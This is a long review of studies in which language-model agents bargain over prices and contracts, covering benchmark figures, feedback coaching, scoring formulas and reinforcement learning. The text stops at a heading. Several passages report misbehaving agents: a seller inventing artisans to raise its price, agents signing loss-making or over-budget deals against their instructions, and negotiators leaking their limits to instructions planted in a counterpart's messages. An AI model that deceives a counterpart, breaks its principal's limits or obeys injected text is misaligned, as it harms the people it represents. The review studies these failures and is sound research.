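When an impatient buyer with a discount factor of 0.4 opens against a patient seller with a factor of 0.9, the buyer's share *x* is 0.1/0.64, or about 16%. The seller accepts at once, because refusing would gain it nothing. If the seller opens, the buyer gets 0.4 × 16%, or about 6%. The more patient seller gets most of the surplus in both cases, and neither side has a reason to delay.

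When the seller doesn't know the buyer's demand, the number of rounds depends on who makes the first offer. If the buyer does, the size of its order reveals its demand, and the parties settle in round one. If the seller does, it makes an offer that suits a buyer with high demand. Such a buyer accepts, while a buyer with low demand refuses and proposes a smaller contract in round two. The average is 1 round when the buyer opens and 1.5 when the seller opens, or 1.25 overall.

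### Good terms, reached slowly

In the 2,160 negotiations where each model bargained with a copy of itself, the models reached agreement 98.9% of the time, took 2.98 rounds on average and captured 95.4% of the possible joint gain. They lost 4.56 percentage points of that gain: 2.89 from poorly chosen terms, 1.11 from failed talks and 0.56 from contracts that lost money for one side. The study's other 7,680 negotiations varied the pairing, the message format or the prompt.

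Some of the delay came from sellers' opening proposals, which averaged 60.5 units. The ideal was 80 when demand was high and 40 when it was low, so the quantity needed correcting in either case. Buyers who opened asked for close to the ideal amounts, 77.8 and 41.6 units. But negotiations lasted about as long when the buyer opened (2.97 rounds) as when the seller did (2.99), so much of the delay probably came from haggling over the payment.

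How much of the joint gain the agents lose to delay depends on their discount factors. When both sides had a factor of 0.9, the agents realised 95.2% of the joint gain before discounting and 74.7% after it. With an impatient buyer (0.4), the figures were 95.0% and 61.2%. Discounting also changes the ranking of models. Alibaba's flagship Qwen3-Max captured 98.7% of the joint gain but took the most rounds, 3.75, and came last of the nine after discounting, at 50.8%.

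These losses are real only if the discount factor in the prompt reflects a real loss from delay. Two models exchange offers in seconds, so a firm would hardly notice one extra round unless a person had to approve each offer. When Liang and Xu removed discounting from the prompt, talks between equally patient parties grew from 3.39 rounds to 4.02, and the joint gain did not change. The agents do respond to a stated penalty for delay, but far less than the theory predicts.

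### Contracts that lose money

All the agents had instructions to refuse any contract with a negative expected profit. The baseline models still accepted such contracts in 134 of 697 deals (19.2%). The rate was 36.2% for GPT-4o-mini, 20.0% for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B and 2.9% for Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash. Gemini-2.5-Flash can reason at length before it answers, as can all six middle and flagship models, which almost never made this mistake. The two models that cannot are also the oldest in the study, so although reasoning is the obvious explanation for the difference, the design cannot separate its effect from that of age.

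Most of the errors were in arithmetic. In 109 of 138 cases the buyer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn. For example, a buyer with low demand who orders 40 units for 2,300 will sell only about 36 of them on average, for 2,161, and so can expect to lose about 139. If the buyer instead multiplies all 40 units by the retail price, it gets 2,400 and seems to make a profit of 100. The seller has a much simpler calculation, because it only has to compare the payment with its costs, and sellers lost money less often (1.4% of deals, against 5.1% for buyers).

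### Who gets the surplus

When a model bargained with a copy of itself, the buyer's average share across the three tiers was 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's. To test whether these shares reflect how well each provider's models buy, Liang and Xu also had the three flagships bargain with one another. All 1,440 of these negotiations ended in agreement.

| Flagship | Share as buyer against its own copy | Share as buyer against the other two | Share as seller against the other two |
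|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 53.9% | 66.7% | 47.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 37.9% | 54.7% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3-Max | 91.4% | about 60% | 27.3% |

As a buyer, Qwen3-Max took 91.4% against a copy of itself but only about 60% against the other two sellers, so its extreme result against itself came mostly from weak selling. Gemini-3-Pro looked unremarkable against its own copy but was the strongest negotiator when paired with other models. A test in which a model plays both sides can't distinguish a strong buyer from a weak seller, and that difference matters to a company choosing an agent.

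When two models from the same provider bargained with each other, the stronger one did better as both seller and buyer. GPT-5.2 gave up 35.2% of the surplus when selling to the smaller GPT-5-mini, which gave up 52.3% when the roles were reversed. GPT-5.2 also held out 0.43 rounds longer as seller and earned $931 per contract, compared with $680 for GPT-5-mini.

The researchers also report that patience accounts for 90% of the explained variation in how the parties split the surplus. Their statistical model explains only 15.4% of the variation, so patience accounts for about 14% of the total. The model's four factors do not include the provider, so the 90% figure cannot show that patience matters more than the choice of provider.

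Patience clearly affects how the agents split the surplus. When the buyer is impatient and the seller is patient, theory predicts that the buyer gets about 13% of the surplus, but the agents gave it 40.2%. When the roles are reversed, theory predicts about 91%, and the buyer got 70.9%. For all nine models, the split shifted in the predicted direction but by much less than predicted, ending up closer to even.

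Because patience is set in the prompt, a principal could have its agent claim more or less of it than the principal really has. Liang and Xu call the real cost of waiting economic patience and the prompted value strategic patience. They tried prompted values of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 against a counterpart with 0.9. When the principal's true value was 0.9, prompting that value worked best for all nine models as sellers, but five of the nine did better as buyers with a lower value. GPT-4o-mini gained 278 per contract at 0.7, where the average contract creates about 1,560 of surplus.

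When the principal's true patience was 0.7, seven of the nine models earned more as sellers by claiming 0.9. Permutation tests, which shuffle the labels to see how large a difference chance alone would produce, confirm that the prompted value matters. But the gain is somewhat overstated because it comes from picking the best of three noisy averages. The experiment also states each side's patience in the other side's prompt, so the other agent has no reason to doubt it. A bluff about patience would presumably be worth less in a real negotiation, where the other side could question it.

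### Five models against one another

In December 2026 Yale University publicised an analysis of 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading models. Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations* (2026) relays the announcement, which doesn't name the models or the winner. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) reported a tournament in April that matches this description, and four of its five researchers work at Yale. The tournament's models all date from 2025, so the ranking is now of more historical than practical interest, and the patterns of play are more useful.

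Every model bought from and sold to every model, including itself, for a total of 25 pairings. Each pairing bargained over the same 600 goods from Craigslist and Amazon listings, and a deal was possible for 400 of them. The agents used commands to make an offer, accept or reject one, send a message, look up past prices, wait or quit. A price counted as an offer only if the agent entered it with the offer command. The seller always opened with a listing price.

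| Model | Surplus efficiency as buyer | Surplus efficiency as seller |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 46.3% | 73.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 43.4% | 66.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 33.1% | 45.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 32.1% | 54.9% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 21.0% | 54.7% |

Averaged over the five models, sellers won about 59% of the surplus and buyers 35%, and the remaining 6% was lost because the talks failed. A likely reason for the imbalance is that sellers could name the first price.

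As a seller, OpenAI's o3 opened at about three times its reservation price, while the other models opened at about twice theirs. o3 then gave up more than half of its remaining margin each round. It had the highest agreement rate on feasible episodes in both roles, 98.0% as buyer and 95.6% as seller. Gemini-2.5-Flash was the most accommodating buyer, conceding 67% of its remaining margin per round, and it had the smallest share of the surplus and the lowest agreement rate, 86.4%.

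Bergemann and colleagues conclude that a high opening followed by steady concessions wins more and loses fewer deals. Five models are a small sample for this conclusion, and they differ in much besides their openings. The prompt also advised every model to open aggressively and make shrinking concessions, so the ranking partly reflects how well each one followed this advice. Giving a single model different opening prices would be a better test.

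### Broken limits and budgets

The same tournament shows that a strong counterpart can push an agent past its limit. In the 200 infeasible episodes per pairing, GPT-4.1 as seller made a losing deal in 2.3% of cases across its five opponents, and Gemini-2.5-Flash did so in 1.9%. Against o3 alone, the rates were 11.5% and 9.5%. These are exactly five times the overall rates, so neither seller made a losing deal with the other four buyers. A test against only those weaker buyers would have found no losing deals by either model.

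An agent's bargaining mistakes can harm the person it represents. *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes a simulated iPhone sale in which the buyer hoped to spend $500. The agent talked the seller down from the usual price of about $1,000 and bought the phone for $900. The agent may have treated the discount as a success, but the price was still $400 over the buyer's budget.

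The article also reports that buyers with weaker agents paid around 2% more than when the two agents were equally capable. That 2% is a share of the price, but the two sides bargain over the surplus, which is usually much smaller. In the running example, 2% of a price of 90 is 1.8, or 9% of the surplus of 20. With a much smaller surplus, the same 2% could be most of what the buyer stood to gain.

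Liang and Xu recommend that firms use a program to check every contract before it takes effect, at least when the firms rely on weaker models. For a single price, the program only has to compare two numbers, and this check would have stopped the purchase at $900. Checking their supply contracts also requires calculating expected sales, which a program can do more reliably than the models that got it wrong. Such a check catches deals beyond an agent's limit, but not deals within the limit that give most of the surplus to the other side.

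### Letting a rule choose the price

In 2024, Xia, He and colleagues proposed another approach for buyers, called OG-Narrator. An offer generator, which is ordinary code, chooses the price, and a language model, the narrator, writes the message around it. The 2018 system by He and colleagues had already separated the choice of move from the wording, but it used a trained model to choose the move.

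Nguyen, Wang and Bras (2026), in *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation*, apply the idea to freight. A broker has to find a carrier for each load at the lowest possible rate, somewhere between a floor and a ceiling, and it has a target rate in between. In round *t* of *T* their rule offers

floor + (*t*/*T*)^(1/β) × (target − floor).

The broker concedes early when the exponent β is large and holds out until the deadline when it is small. The rule sets β to 3 divided by the distance from floor to target, in percent of the floor, so the broker concedes faster when there is less to win. Suppose the floor is $2,000 and there are ten rounds. If the target is $2,020, the distance is 1% and β is 3, so by round five the broker has moved 79% of the way from floor to target and offers $2,016. If the target is $2,150, the distance is 7.5% and β is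 0.4, so by round five the broker has moved only 18% of the way and offers $2,027.

If market conditions change the target during a negotiation, the formula might produce a lower offer than the one before, which a carrier would take as bad faith. To avoid this, the broker finds the point on the new curve that matches its last offer and continues from there. If its last offer exceeds the new target, it repeats that offer. Nguyen and colleagues prove that under this rule the broker never lowers its offer, however prices change.

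The study compared this rule with a 20-billion-parameter language model that chose its own prices, with both negotiating against five programmed carriers. The model reached agreement in 69.6% of negotiations and the rule in 64.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. When they did reach a deal, the rule saved 69.0% of the distance between ceiling and floor, and the model saved 64.2%. If failed negotiations count as zero savings, the averages are about 44% for the rule and 45% for the model. The model took back an offer 2.64 times per negotiation, while the rule never did. The model's prompt deliberately left out any instruction against taking back offers.

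The rule's weakness is that it adjusts little to the carrier. Against a stubborn carrier, which barely changes its price and leaves after round eight if the broker's offer is too low, the rule closed 4.4% of the deals and the language model 32.9%. The model's prompt told it to concede faster as the deadline approached, which probably explains much of the difference. A rule can also make talks longer. In a larger run with rules only, a firm rule took 7.47 rounds on average and reached agreement in 66.0% of cases, while one that conceded early took 6.36 rounds and reached agreement in 72.3%. The extra rounds take almost no computing, but with a ten-round limit they also mean more failures.

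In return, the firm gets prices it can reproduce and explain, and it can change the language model without changing how it bargains. Instructions planted in a carrier's message cannot reach the part of the system that sets the price. Some negotiators in the MIT competition lacked this protection and revealed their limits when the other side's message told them to.

Whether a rule also bargains better than a model depends on the model. The freight comparison used a small one. In TERMS-Bench, the 30% rule beat GPT-4o-mini by a wide margin but lost to the other 12 models, to ten of them by an even wider margin. The near-optimal policy in that test is also a rule, and it beat all of the models, but only because the researchers could build it with full knowledge of the counterpart's program, which they wouldn't have for a real counterpart.

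### Training with separate offers

Keeping binding offers apart from the messages also makes it possible to train a model on the results, because a program can score thousands of negotiations without guessing whether a price in the conversation was an offer. Separating the offers does not by itself ensure better terms. When Albayaydh and Zhao moved Llama 3.1 8B from free conversation to fixed-format offers, the joint gain in the deals it reached stayed at about 75% of the maximum. With Meta's larger Llama 4 Scout, the joint gain rose from 76% to 84%.

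Bergemann and colleagues used their command-based setting to train two small open models from Alibaba, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. The models first learned to imitate negotiations between copies of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. Then they bargained with GPT-4.1 and received a reward after each episode (reinforcement learning). The researchers tested them against GPT-4.1 and o3-mini, which they had not bargained with in training.

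Imitation training made the models bargain harder. As a buyer facing GPT-4.1, the 8B model raised its share of the surplus in completed deals from 22.4% to 40.8%, and it also closed more deals. The 14B model won a larger share as seller, but its agreement rate on feasible episodes fell from 97.3% to 49.3%, so it captured less surplus overall. Reinforcement learning then reversed most of these changes. The 8B buyer's share fell to 20.4%, and the 14B seller reached agreement in 99.0% of feasible episodes with 40.2% of the surplus, almost the same as before imitation training.

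The researchers blame the reward for these losing deals. It gives up to 0.5 points each for readable commands, commands that run without errors and consistent offers, plus the agent's share of the surplus. An agent can earn 1.5 points whether it correctly walks away from a bad deal or signs it, because its share of a bad deal counts as zero and not as a loss. The 8B model's results as seller fit this explanation. Against o3-mini, it made losing deals in 4.0% of infeasible episodes before training, 0.25% after imitation and 6.5% after reinforcement learning.

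The reward does not explain why the 8B buyer's share of the surplus fell. After imitation, the buyer won about 28% of the surplus over all feasible episodes with GPT-4.1, including failed talks. After reinforcement learning, its share in the deals it closed was 20.4%, so it would have won less than before even if it had closed every deal. Yet the last part of the reward is meant to raise this share. The training may have concentrated on the points for well-formed commands, or it may have worked badly with a model of this size. Bergemann and colleagues propose an explicit penalty for deals beyond the agent's limit, which would teach a seller to refuse them but would probably not restore the buyer's lost share.

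## A feedback agent that coaches the negotiator

A feedback agent can coach a negotiator without the access to model weights or the thousands of practice negotiations that reinforcement learning requires. After an episode, a second model reads the transcript and writes advice, which the researcher's program puts into the negotiator's prompt for the next episode. Unlike a mediator, the feedback agent works for only one side. Its advice covers how to bargain, unlike the trust scores that some agents update after an episode. A company can coach any model it rents, but Bergemann and colleagues point out that the gains depend on how well the underlying model can reason about strategy.

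### The balloon experiment

Fu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Language Model Negotiation with Self-Play and In-Context Learning from AI Feedback*, built the version of this loop that later studies copied. It used four models: a seller and a buyer that haggled over a balloon, a moderator that decided when the talks had ended, and a critic that coached one of the two players.

The researchers fixed the opening lines, so the seller always began by asking $20 and the buyer always answered by asking whether it would take $10. Players who followed the rules could therefore only settle between those prices. The agents also didn't have to choose an opening offer, which makes agreement easier than in a real negotiation.

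The moderator, GPT-3.5-turbo, read the last four exchanges and labelled the talks as ongoing, ended in a deal or ended without one. It recognised deals more reliably than breakdowns. The researchers added exchanges it had mislabelled to its prompt, with the correct labels, until they judged by inspection that it was right about 90% of the time. The remaining errors matter because one of the study's main results is a change in the agreement rate.

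After each episode, the critic read all of the coached player's transcripts so far and its own earlier advice, then wrote three suggestions. The player began the next episode with the transcripts and suggestions in its prompt, while its rival started with an empty history. The rival was always GPT-3.5-turbo, and the critic always ran on the same model as the player it coached.

In one example, a seller running on Claude Instant, a small Anthropic model, sold the balloon for $16. The critic advised it to stress how rare the balloon was, build rapport, and mention other interested buyers. In the next episode, the seller described a one-of-a-kind balloon made by expert artisans and got $17. The seller apparently invented the artisans, but judged by price alone, it bargained better.

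Some models could not take part or could not learn. Cohere's Command, as the seller, refused $10 and then accepted $8. AI21's Jurassic-2 could follow the rules but kept playing the same way whatever the critic advised.

### Better prices, more broken talks

The researchers ran the game 500 times and compared the average price before and after one session of feedback. As a baseline, they wrote ten suggestions themselves and gave the seller three chosen at random.

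| Seller | Before feedback | After the critic's advice | After random human advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | $16.26 | $17.03 | $16.83 |
| Claude Instant | $14.74 | $15.98 | $16.33 |
| Claude v1.3 | $15.40 | $16.98 | $16.89 |

All three sellers improved, but generic advice drawn at random worked about as well as advice from a critic that had read the transcript. The sellers might have improved without any advice, since the coached seller also had its old transcript, and in the example above it promised to beat the previous price of $16. The table has no condition in which the seller replays the game with its transcript but no suggestions, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the advice and how much from a second attempt.

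Coaching helped weaker models less than stronger ones when they acted as buyers. The price fell by $0.20 for Claude Instant and $0.50 for GPT-3.5-turbo, compared with $1.20 for Claude v1.3 and $3.00 for GPT-4.

Fu and colleagues then ran 200 series of five episodes, with new advice after each episode. GPT-4 kept improving through all five, while most other models stopped improving after about three, and Claude Instant improved at most once. As sellers, the models got higher prices from one episode to the next but reached agreement steadily less often. Coached buyers paid less and also failed to reach a deal more often. GPT-4 had the best combination of price and agreement rate. GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 both wrote longer replies with coaching. Claude's were longer than GPT-4's, but it got worse prices and fewer deals.

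The average price covers only completed deals, so a seller can raise it by walking away from low offers. Whether coaching raises total profit depends on how many deals the seller loses and on what the balloon cost the seller, which the game doesn't specify. Assuming a cost of $10, GPT-3.5-turbo made an average profit of $6.26 per deal before the critic's advice and $7.03 after it. Coaching would therefore raise its total profit if it still closed more than 6.26/7.03 = 89% as many deals as before. For Claude v1.3, the threshold would be 77%. The study shows agreement rates only as curves, and without a reservation price we can't tell which of the failed negotiations were mistakes.

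### The same loop on a used car

A used-car exercise from business schools does set limits on the price. The seller of a Honda Accord can trade it in to a dealer for $12,500, and the buyer can get a Ford for $13,500, so they have a surplus of $1,000 to divide. In *ACE*, Shea, Kallala and colleagues (2024) ran 100 negotiations between two models without feedback and 100 in which the buyer received feedback using Fu and colleagues' method. The average price was $12,984 without feedback and $12,788 with it. The standard deviations, which measure the spread of prices around the average, were $554 and $749.

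The $196 difference is 1.5% of the price and statistically significant (p = 0.038), but the 95% confidence interval runs from about $12 to $380. The difference is 0.3 standard deviations, usually considered a small effect. If prices follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen coached buyer would pay less than a randomly chosen uncoached one about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if coaching had no effect. But $196 is almost a fifth of the surplus, which would matter to a firm that buys many cars.

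The spread also implies that some deals broke one party's limit, unless the program misread some prices. If every price lay between $12,500 and $13,500, the standard deviation could be at most about $500, which would require half the deals to be at each end. For the coached runs, which have a lower average, the maximum is about $450. Both reported figures are higher. The coached average is close to the seller's limit, so part of the buyers' gain probably came from sellers who accepted less than the dealer would have paid. Shea and colleagues do not give an agreement rate for these runs, so it is unclear whether coaching also caused more negotiations to end without a deal.

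The same method had a clearer effect on sellers of the same car. In *A Fairness-Driven Method for Learning Human-Compatible Negotiation Strategies* (Shea and Yu, 2024), a GPT-4 seller got $12,968 on average from a GPT-4 buyer, and $13,242 with a prompt produced by the method of Fu and colleagues. The increase is about 0.9 times the spread of prices, three times as large an effect as in the buyer test. Without coaching, the average price was almost exactly halfway between the limits, but individual deals were lopsided. On a scale where 1 means that one side took everything, the average gap between the two sides' gains was 0.57 without coaching and 0.54 with it.

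Advice that helps a model may not help a person. In the main ACE experiment, 374 people bargained as buyers against a GPT-4 seller, first for the car and then for a summer sublet. Between the two negotiations, 129 received feedback by the method of Fu and colleagues, 126 received none, and 119 received feedback from the ACE system. The average rent was $7,751 for the Fu group, $7,827 for the group without feedback, and $7,528 for the ACE group. Only the ACE group improved significantly.

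The ACE system checks for eight mistakes that negotiation teachers look for, and uses formulas to detect some of them. For instance, it flags a buyer's counter-offer that goes more than halfway from the buyer's last offer to the seller's price or the buyer's own limit, whichever is lower. A buyer who has offered $12,000, faces a price of $14,000 and has a limit of $13,500 should therefore offer no more than $12,750. This knowledge comes from outside the transcript, and a critic working only from its own judgement may not supply it. Even so, the seller's limit for the sublet was $7,500, and the rents again vary too widely for all of them to be within the limits. Some of the people's success came from an agent that conceded too easily.

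### Coaching with a measured result

*NegotiationGym* (Mangla, Hokamp and colleagues, 2025) gave the coach a numerical result as well as the transcript. The software can run any negotiation many times and let agents revise their prompts between runs. By default, it shows a model the last ten runs and asks it to rewrite the agent's prompt to raise a utility score, which measures how good the result was for that agent.

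In the test, two GPT-4o agents bargained over a laptop. The program drew new prices for each episode, so an agent could not repeat a price that had worked before. After each episode, the coach saw the transcript, the coached agent's private limit and its utility, and added one sentence of strategy to that agent's prompt. The sentence had to include a recognised tactic and could not repeat earlier advice or mention specific prices. The researchers ran 20 negotiations in each of four conditions: no coach, a coach for the buyer, a coach for the seller, and a coach for each.

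With a limit of 20 turns, every negotiation ended in a deal. Coaching clearly helped the buyer but helped the seller only slightly. Mangla and colleagues suggest that a buyer can try many counter-offers without risking the deal, while a seller is constrained by its minimum price. This explanation fits GPT-4's large gain as a buyer in the balloon game, but it doesn't fit the weaker models' results there.

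With a 10-turn limit, some negotiations failed in every condition. Failures were most common when only the seller had a coach, as Fu and colleagues also found, and least common when both sides had one. Mangla and colleagues describe the faster deals as an emergent by-product because the agents did not know the turn limit. But the coach's prompt instructed it to focus on reaching a good deal faster whenever an episode ended without a deal. With only 20 negotiations per condition, a few episodes could change how the conditions rank by failure rate.

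The reported shares of the surplus are also misleading, because they divide the distance between the seller's minimum and its public asking price and ignore the buyer's budget. Suppose the seller's minimum is $800, the asking price is $1,000 and the buyer's budget is $900. At a price of $900 the buyer gains nothing, but its reported share is half of the surplus. At $950 it loses $50, but its reported share is still a quarter. Each agent's utility is based on its own limit, so the utility curves are better evidence than the shares.

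### A score written into the prompt

Another approach gives the agent a formula for a good result and lets it work out its own score while it bargains. Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback*, call their score HAMBA. It applies to buyers and has three parts:

- Consumer surplus is (*W* − *P*) / (*W* − *C*), where *W* is the most the buyer would pay, *P* the price and *C* the seller's cost. This is the buyer's share of the surplus.
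- Negotiation power is (*A* − *P*) / (*A* − *C*), where *A* is the seller's first asking price. It measures how far the buyer brought the price down.
- Acquisition ratio measures how closely the product matches the one the buyer wanted. A language model turns both product names into lists of numbers, and the ratio compares the lists. A buyer who wanted a DSLR camera gets 1 for a DSLR, 0.78 for a digital camera and 0.59 for an action camera.

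The score is 1.0139 × consumer surplus + 0.8812 × negotiation power + 1.1049 × acquisition ratio, with a maximum of 3. An episode without a deal scores 0. Suppose the buyer would pay up to $500 for the DSLR, the seller's cost is $400 and the first asking price is $550. If they agree on $450, the buyer scores 0.51 + 0.59 + 1.10 = 2.20.

The agent's prompt contains this formula and an instruction to maximise the score. The agent does not know the seller's cost, so its instructions are to assume the lowest realistic cost and revise this estimate as the talks go on. In one episode, the buyer first assumed a cost of $300, then raised this to $350 when the seller conceded little. The agent has no separate coach and receives no information from outside the conversation.

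Oh and colleagues tested the method on BargainArena, a set of simulated markets for nine products, from cups to smartphones. Every market except the plain one allows deception. One lets both sides deceive but is otherwise plain, and others add a monopoly, payment by instalments or a seller with a bad reputation. Some versions let the buyer choose among several products. Before any coaching, a monopoly lowered the average agreement rate by 3.3 points with one product and by 8.8 points with several.

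The researchers also report that permission to deceive raised agreement rates by 10.62 points, but in their table the average rate was 78.4% in the plain market and 78.6% in the deceptive one. The 10.62 points are the difference in agreement rates between one product and several within the deceptive market.

The 2025 paper reports that the formula raised the agreement rate by 19.3 points for GPT-4o and by 14.4 points for both GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5-turbo. The scores rose by 0.50, 0.05 and 0.39. Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026), in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, then repeated the tests with newer models. MERIT is the same formula with the same weights under a new name, and the new benchmark, AgoraBench, has the same markets. These are results for single products from the 2026 paper, where the ordinary prompt asks the agent to reason before each move:

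| Buyer | Score, ordinary prompt | Score with the formula | Agreement rate, ordinary prompt | Agreement rate with the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.143 | 1.450 | 73.0% | 97.1% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 1.248 | 1.510 | 86.9% | 99.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.354 | 1.841 | 76.0% | 99.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.325 | 1.413 | 89.3% | 91.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.457 | 1.778 | 99.8% | 99.8% |
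| GPT-5.1 | 1.849 | 2.027 | 99.6% | 99.1% |

The first three buyers faced a Gemini 1.5 Pro seller and the last three a DeepSeek-V3.2 seller. For the older models, the formula mainly produced more deals. The two strongest newer models already reached a deal almost every time, so their gains came from better prices.

The size of the gain for older models is uncertain because the baseline score differs between tables. With the ordinary prompt and the same seller, GPT-4o-mini scored 1.143 in the 2026 paper, 1.393 in the main comparison of the 2025 paper and 1.707 in a ranking in its appendix. With the formula it scored 1.450 in both papers, which is well above the first baseline, slightly above the second and below the third.

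The 2026 paper also reports profits in dollars. Given the limits in the 2025 paper, the average product has a surplus of about $77. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made $6.10 per episode with the ordinary prompt, or 8% of that surplus, and $19.60 with the formula. GPT-5.1's profit rose from $22.50 to $30.70, and DeepSeek-V3.2's from $14.40 to $24.10. Claude made more, $40.60, when a rule set its prices, raising them in equal steps from half its budget to the full budget, although it then closed only 67.1% of its deals. Its score was also higher with the rule (1.856) than with the formula. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek did worse with the rule than with the formula because too many sellers left.

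The benefit seems to come from making the buyer think about the seller, rather than from the formula itself. Oh and colleagues also tried a plain prompt that asked the buyer, before each move, to consider the seller's likely cost, flexibility and reaction to the next offer. GPT-4o's score on single products rose from 1.120 to 1.636 with this prompt, compared with 1.606 with the formula. The plain prompt also scored slightly higher in the other three comparisons, which covered several products and Gemini 1.5 Pro. It is not independent of the formula, because a model wrote it after reading dialogues that used the formula. With the formula, 21 of 82 sentences in GPT-4o's private reasoning were about the seller's costs or likely moves, compared with 1 of 48 without it.

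### Checking the score against human judgement

The weights in the formula come from a survey in which people read pairs of negotiations and chose the one they considered better for the buyer. The two buyers got the same product in half of the pairs and different products in the other half. The researchers chose the weights that best predicted people's choices under the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability that people prefer one negotiation to the other.

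To check the result, they compared the full score with a measure based only on profit, using the area under the ROC curve. This is the chance that a measure ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The full score reached 0.80 and profit alone 0.68.

This is weaker support than it seems. The researchers fitted the weights to the survey answers and mention no separate answers for the test, which favours the measure with more weights to adjust. Profit also doesn't measure whether the buyer got the right product, which was the deciding difference in half of the pairs. The 2025 paper describes 20 participants and the 2026 paper describes 180, 20 for each product, yet the weights are identical to four decimal places. The 2026 paper adds that the researchers kept only people who chose the expected answer in at least seven of ten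 check questions, which removes careless answers but perhaps also some real disagreement. Above all, the participants judged other people's purchases, and a principal who has to pay may care more about price.

The 2026 paper also fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, to reproduce the buyer's side of the preferred dialogues. With several products to choose from, the agreement rate rose from 65.3% to 93.1% and the score from 0.986 to 1.459, slightly above the formula's 1.410. With a single product, the agreement rate rose only from 89.3% to 89.6%, a difference of about one episode in 450, and the score from 1.325 to 1.332. The training dialogues came only from the deceptive market, against GPT and Gemini sellers, so the gain with several products carried over to markets and a seller that the model had not trained on.

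### How the goal changes the agreement rate

These studies differ on whether feedback produces more deals or fewer, largely because they reward different things. For example, when the seller offers $490, the camera buyer with a $500 limit can accept or hold out for $450 and risk losing the deal. Whether holding out is worthwhile depends on how likely it is to succeed and on what the study rewards.

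| What the buyer tries to improve | Value of $490 now | Value of $450 | Value of no deal | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average price of completed deals | $490 | $450 | not counted | above 0% |
| Own surplus | $10 | $50 | 0 | 20% |
| HAMBA or MERIT score | 1.56 | 2.20 | 0 | 71% |

A buyer that wants the lowest average price over completed deals should always hold out, because failed deals do not count toward that average. A buyer that wants the highest surplus should hold out if this has at least a 20% chance of working. With the HAMBA formula, getting the right camera is worth 1.10 points at any price, so the buyer loses a lot if the deal fails and should usually accept. The coaches and agents do not calculate these thresholds, but the results fit this pattern. Advice aimed at price reduced the agreement rate in the balloon game, and the HAMBA formula increased it wherever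 there was room for improvement.

The HAMBA formula rewards some false agreements. At $550, which is $50 over its limit, the camera buyer would score about 0.60, compared with 0 for walking away. The prompts forbid purchases over budget. But in every BargainArena scenario the buyer's budget exceeds the seller's cost, so a deal within both limits is always possible, and the tests cannot show whether the formula makes agents too eager to agree.

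Using the negotiated result as a training reward has similar effects. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a buyer trained on the final price soon learned to open very low, and sellers consistently walked away. With more training, it found a first offer that sellers would engage with, and its agreement rate recovered to about 90%. Training severely penalized going over budget, and the buyer stopped doing so within a few steps as a result.

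*Learning to Sell* (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter seller on a reward that combined surplus with obeying its instructions. The trained seller's final reward was 0.309 higher than that of GPT-5.4, which closed more deals than the other untrained models in the comparison but accepted some poor offers. The trained seller's deal rate also fell at first, but in both studies the agents eventually recovered most of the deals they had lost. The balloon sellers did not do so in five episodes of advice.

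### Can models correct themselves?

A critic that runs on the same model as the player might be no better than the player at finding the player's mistakes. Mangla and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues, which found that models reasoned worse after reviewing their own answers without outside information.

*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) suggests that the problem comes partly from how errors are presented to the model. Models often failed to fix errors in their own output but fixed the same errors when they came from someone else. This blind spot averaged 64.5% across the models tested and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Forcing the model to continue with a word that signals a correction reduced it by 89.3% on average, so the models often knew how to fix their errors but did not do so. A critic should help because it reads the negotiation as someone else's transcript.

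A finished negotiation also gives the player some outside information that solving a maths problem does not, namely the price and whether the other side walked away. But the price does not show how much further the other side would have gone, which is what a coach would most need to know. In the balloon game, the critic's advice was no better than random tips, which suggests that the critic learned little from the transcript.

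The balloon game was also unusually easy to learn from, because the rival kept no memory between episodes. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, had two Gemini 2.5 Flash agents bargain over the same item for 20 episodes, with the record of all earlier episodes available. They tried every pairing of seven prompts, including cunning, desperate and fair-minded ones. In most pairings, the first agent did no better in the last five episodes than in the first five. No prompt was best against all the others. They also prove that no single strategy can be best against every counterpart, so advice that worked against one rival may fail against the next.

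Their own method gives the agent a model of its counterpart instead of advice. Before each move, the agent drafts five strategies, each with an offer. A second model, which has read the earlier episodes, plays the counterpart and simulates the rest of the negotiation for each draft. The agent then sends the offer with the best simulated result. The simulations became more accurate as the second model read more episodes, and the method beat rivals that used Fu and colleagues' feedback method.

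Extended reasoning alone was less reliable than simulation. With Alibaba's Qwen3 as the buyer, extended reasoning lowered the average reward by 0.42, while the simulation method raised it by 10.04. With Qwen3 as the seller, reasoning raised it by 11.18 and simulation by 18.54. The simulation uses only the record of past episodes, which the agents that failed to improve also had. So the record contains useful information about the counterpart, but a model that only rereads it or reflects on it often fails to use it.

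## Negotiations among several parties

Recent models almost always reach a deal when two parties negotiate a single price and a deal is possible. When more parties negotiate, a deal has to satisfy more of them, and most of the parties can sometimes agree on terms that are bad for one. Agreement rates then depend heavily on how many parties must consent and on who chooses the package they vote on.

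### A game with six parties

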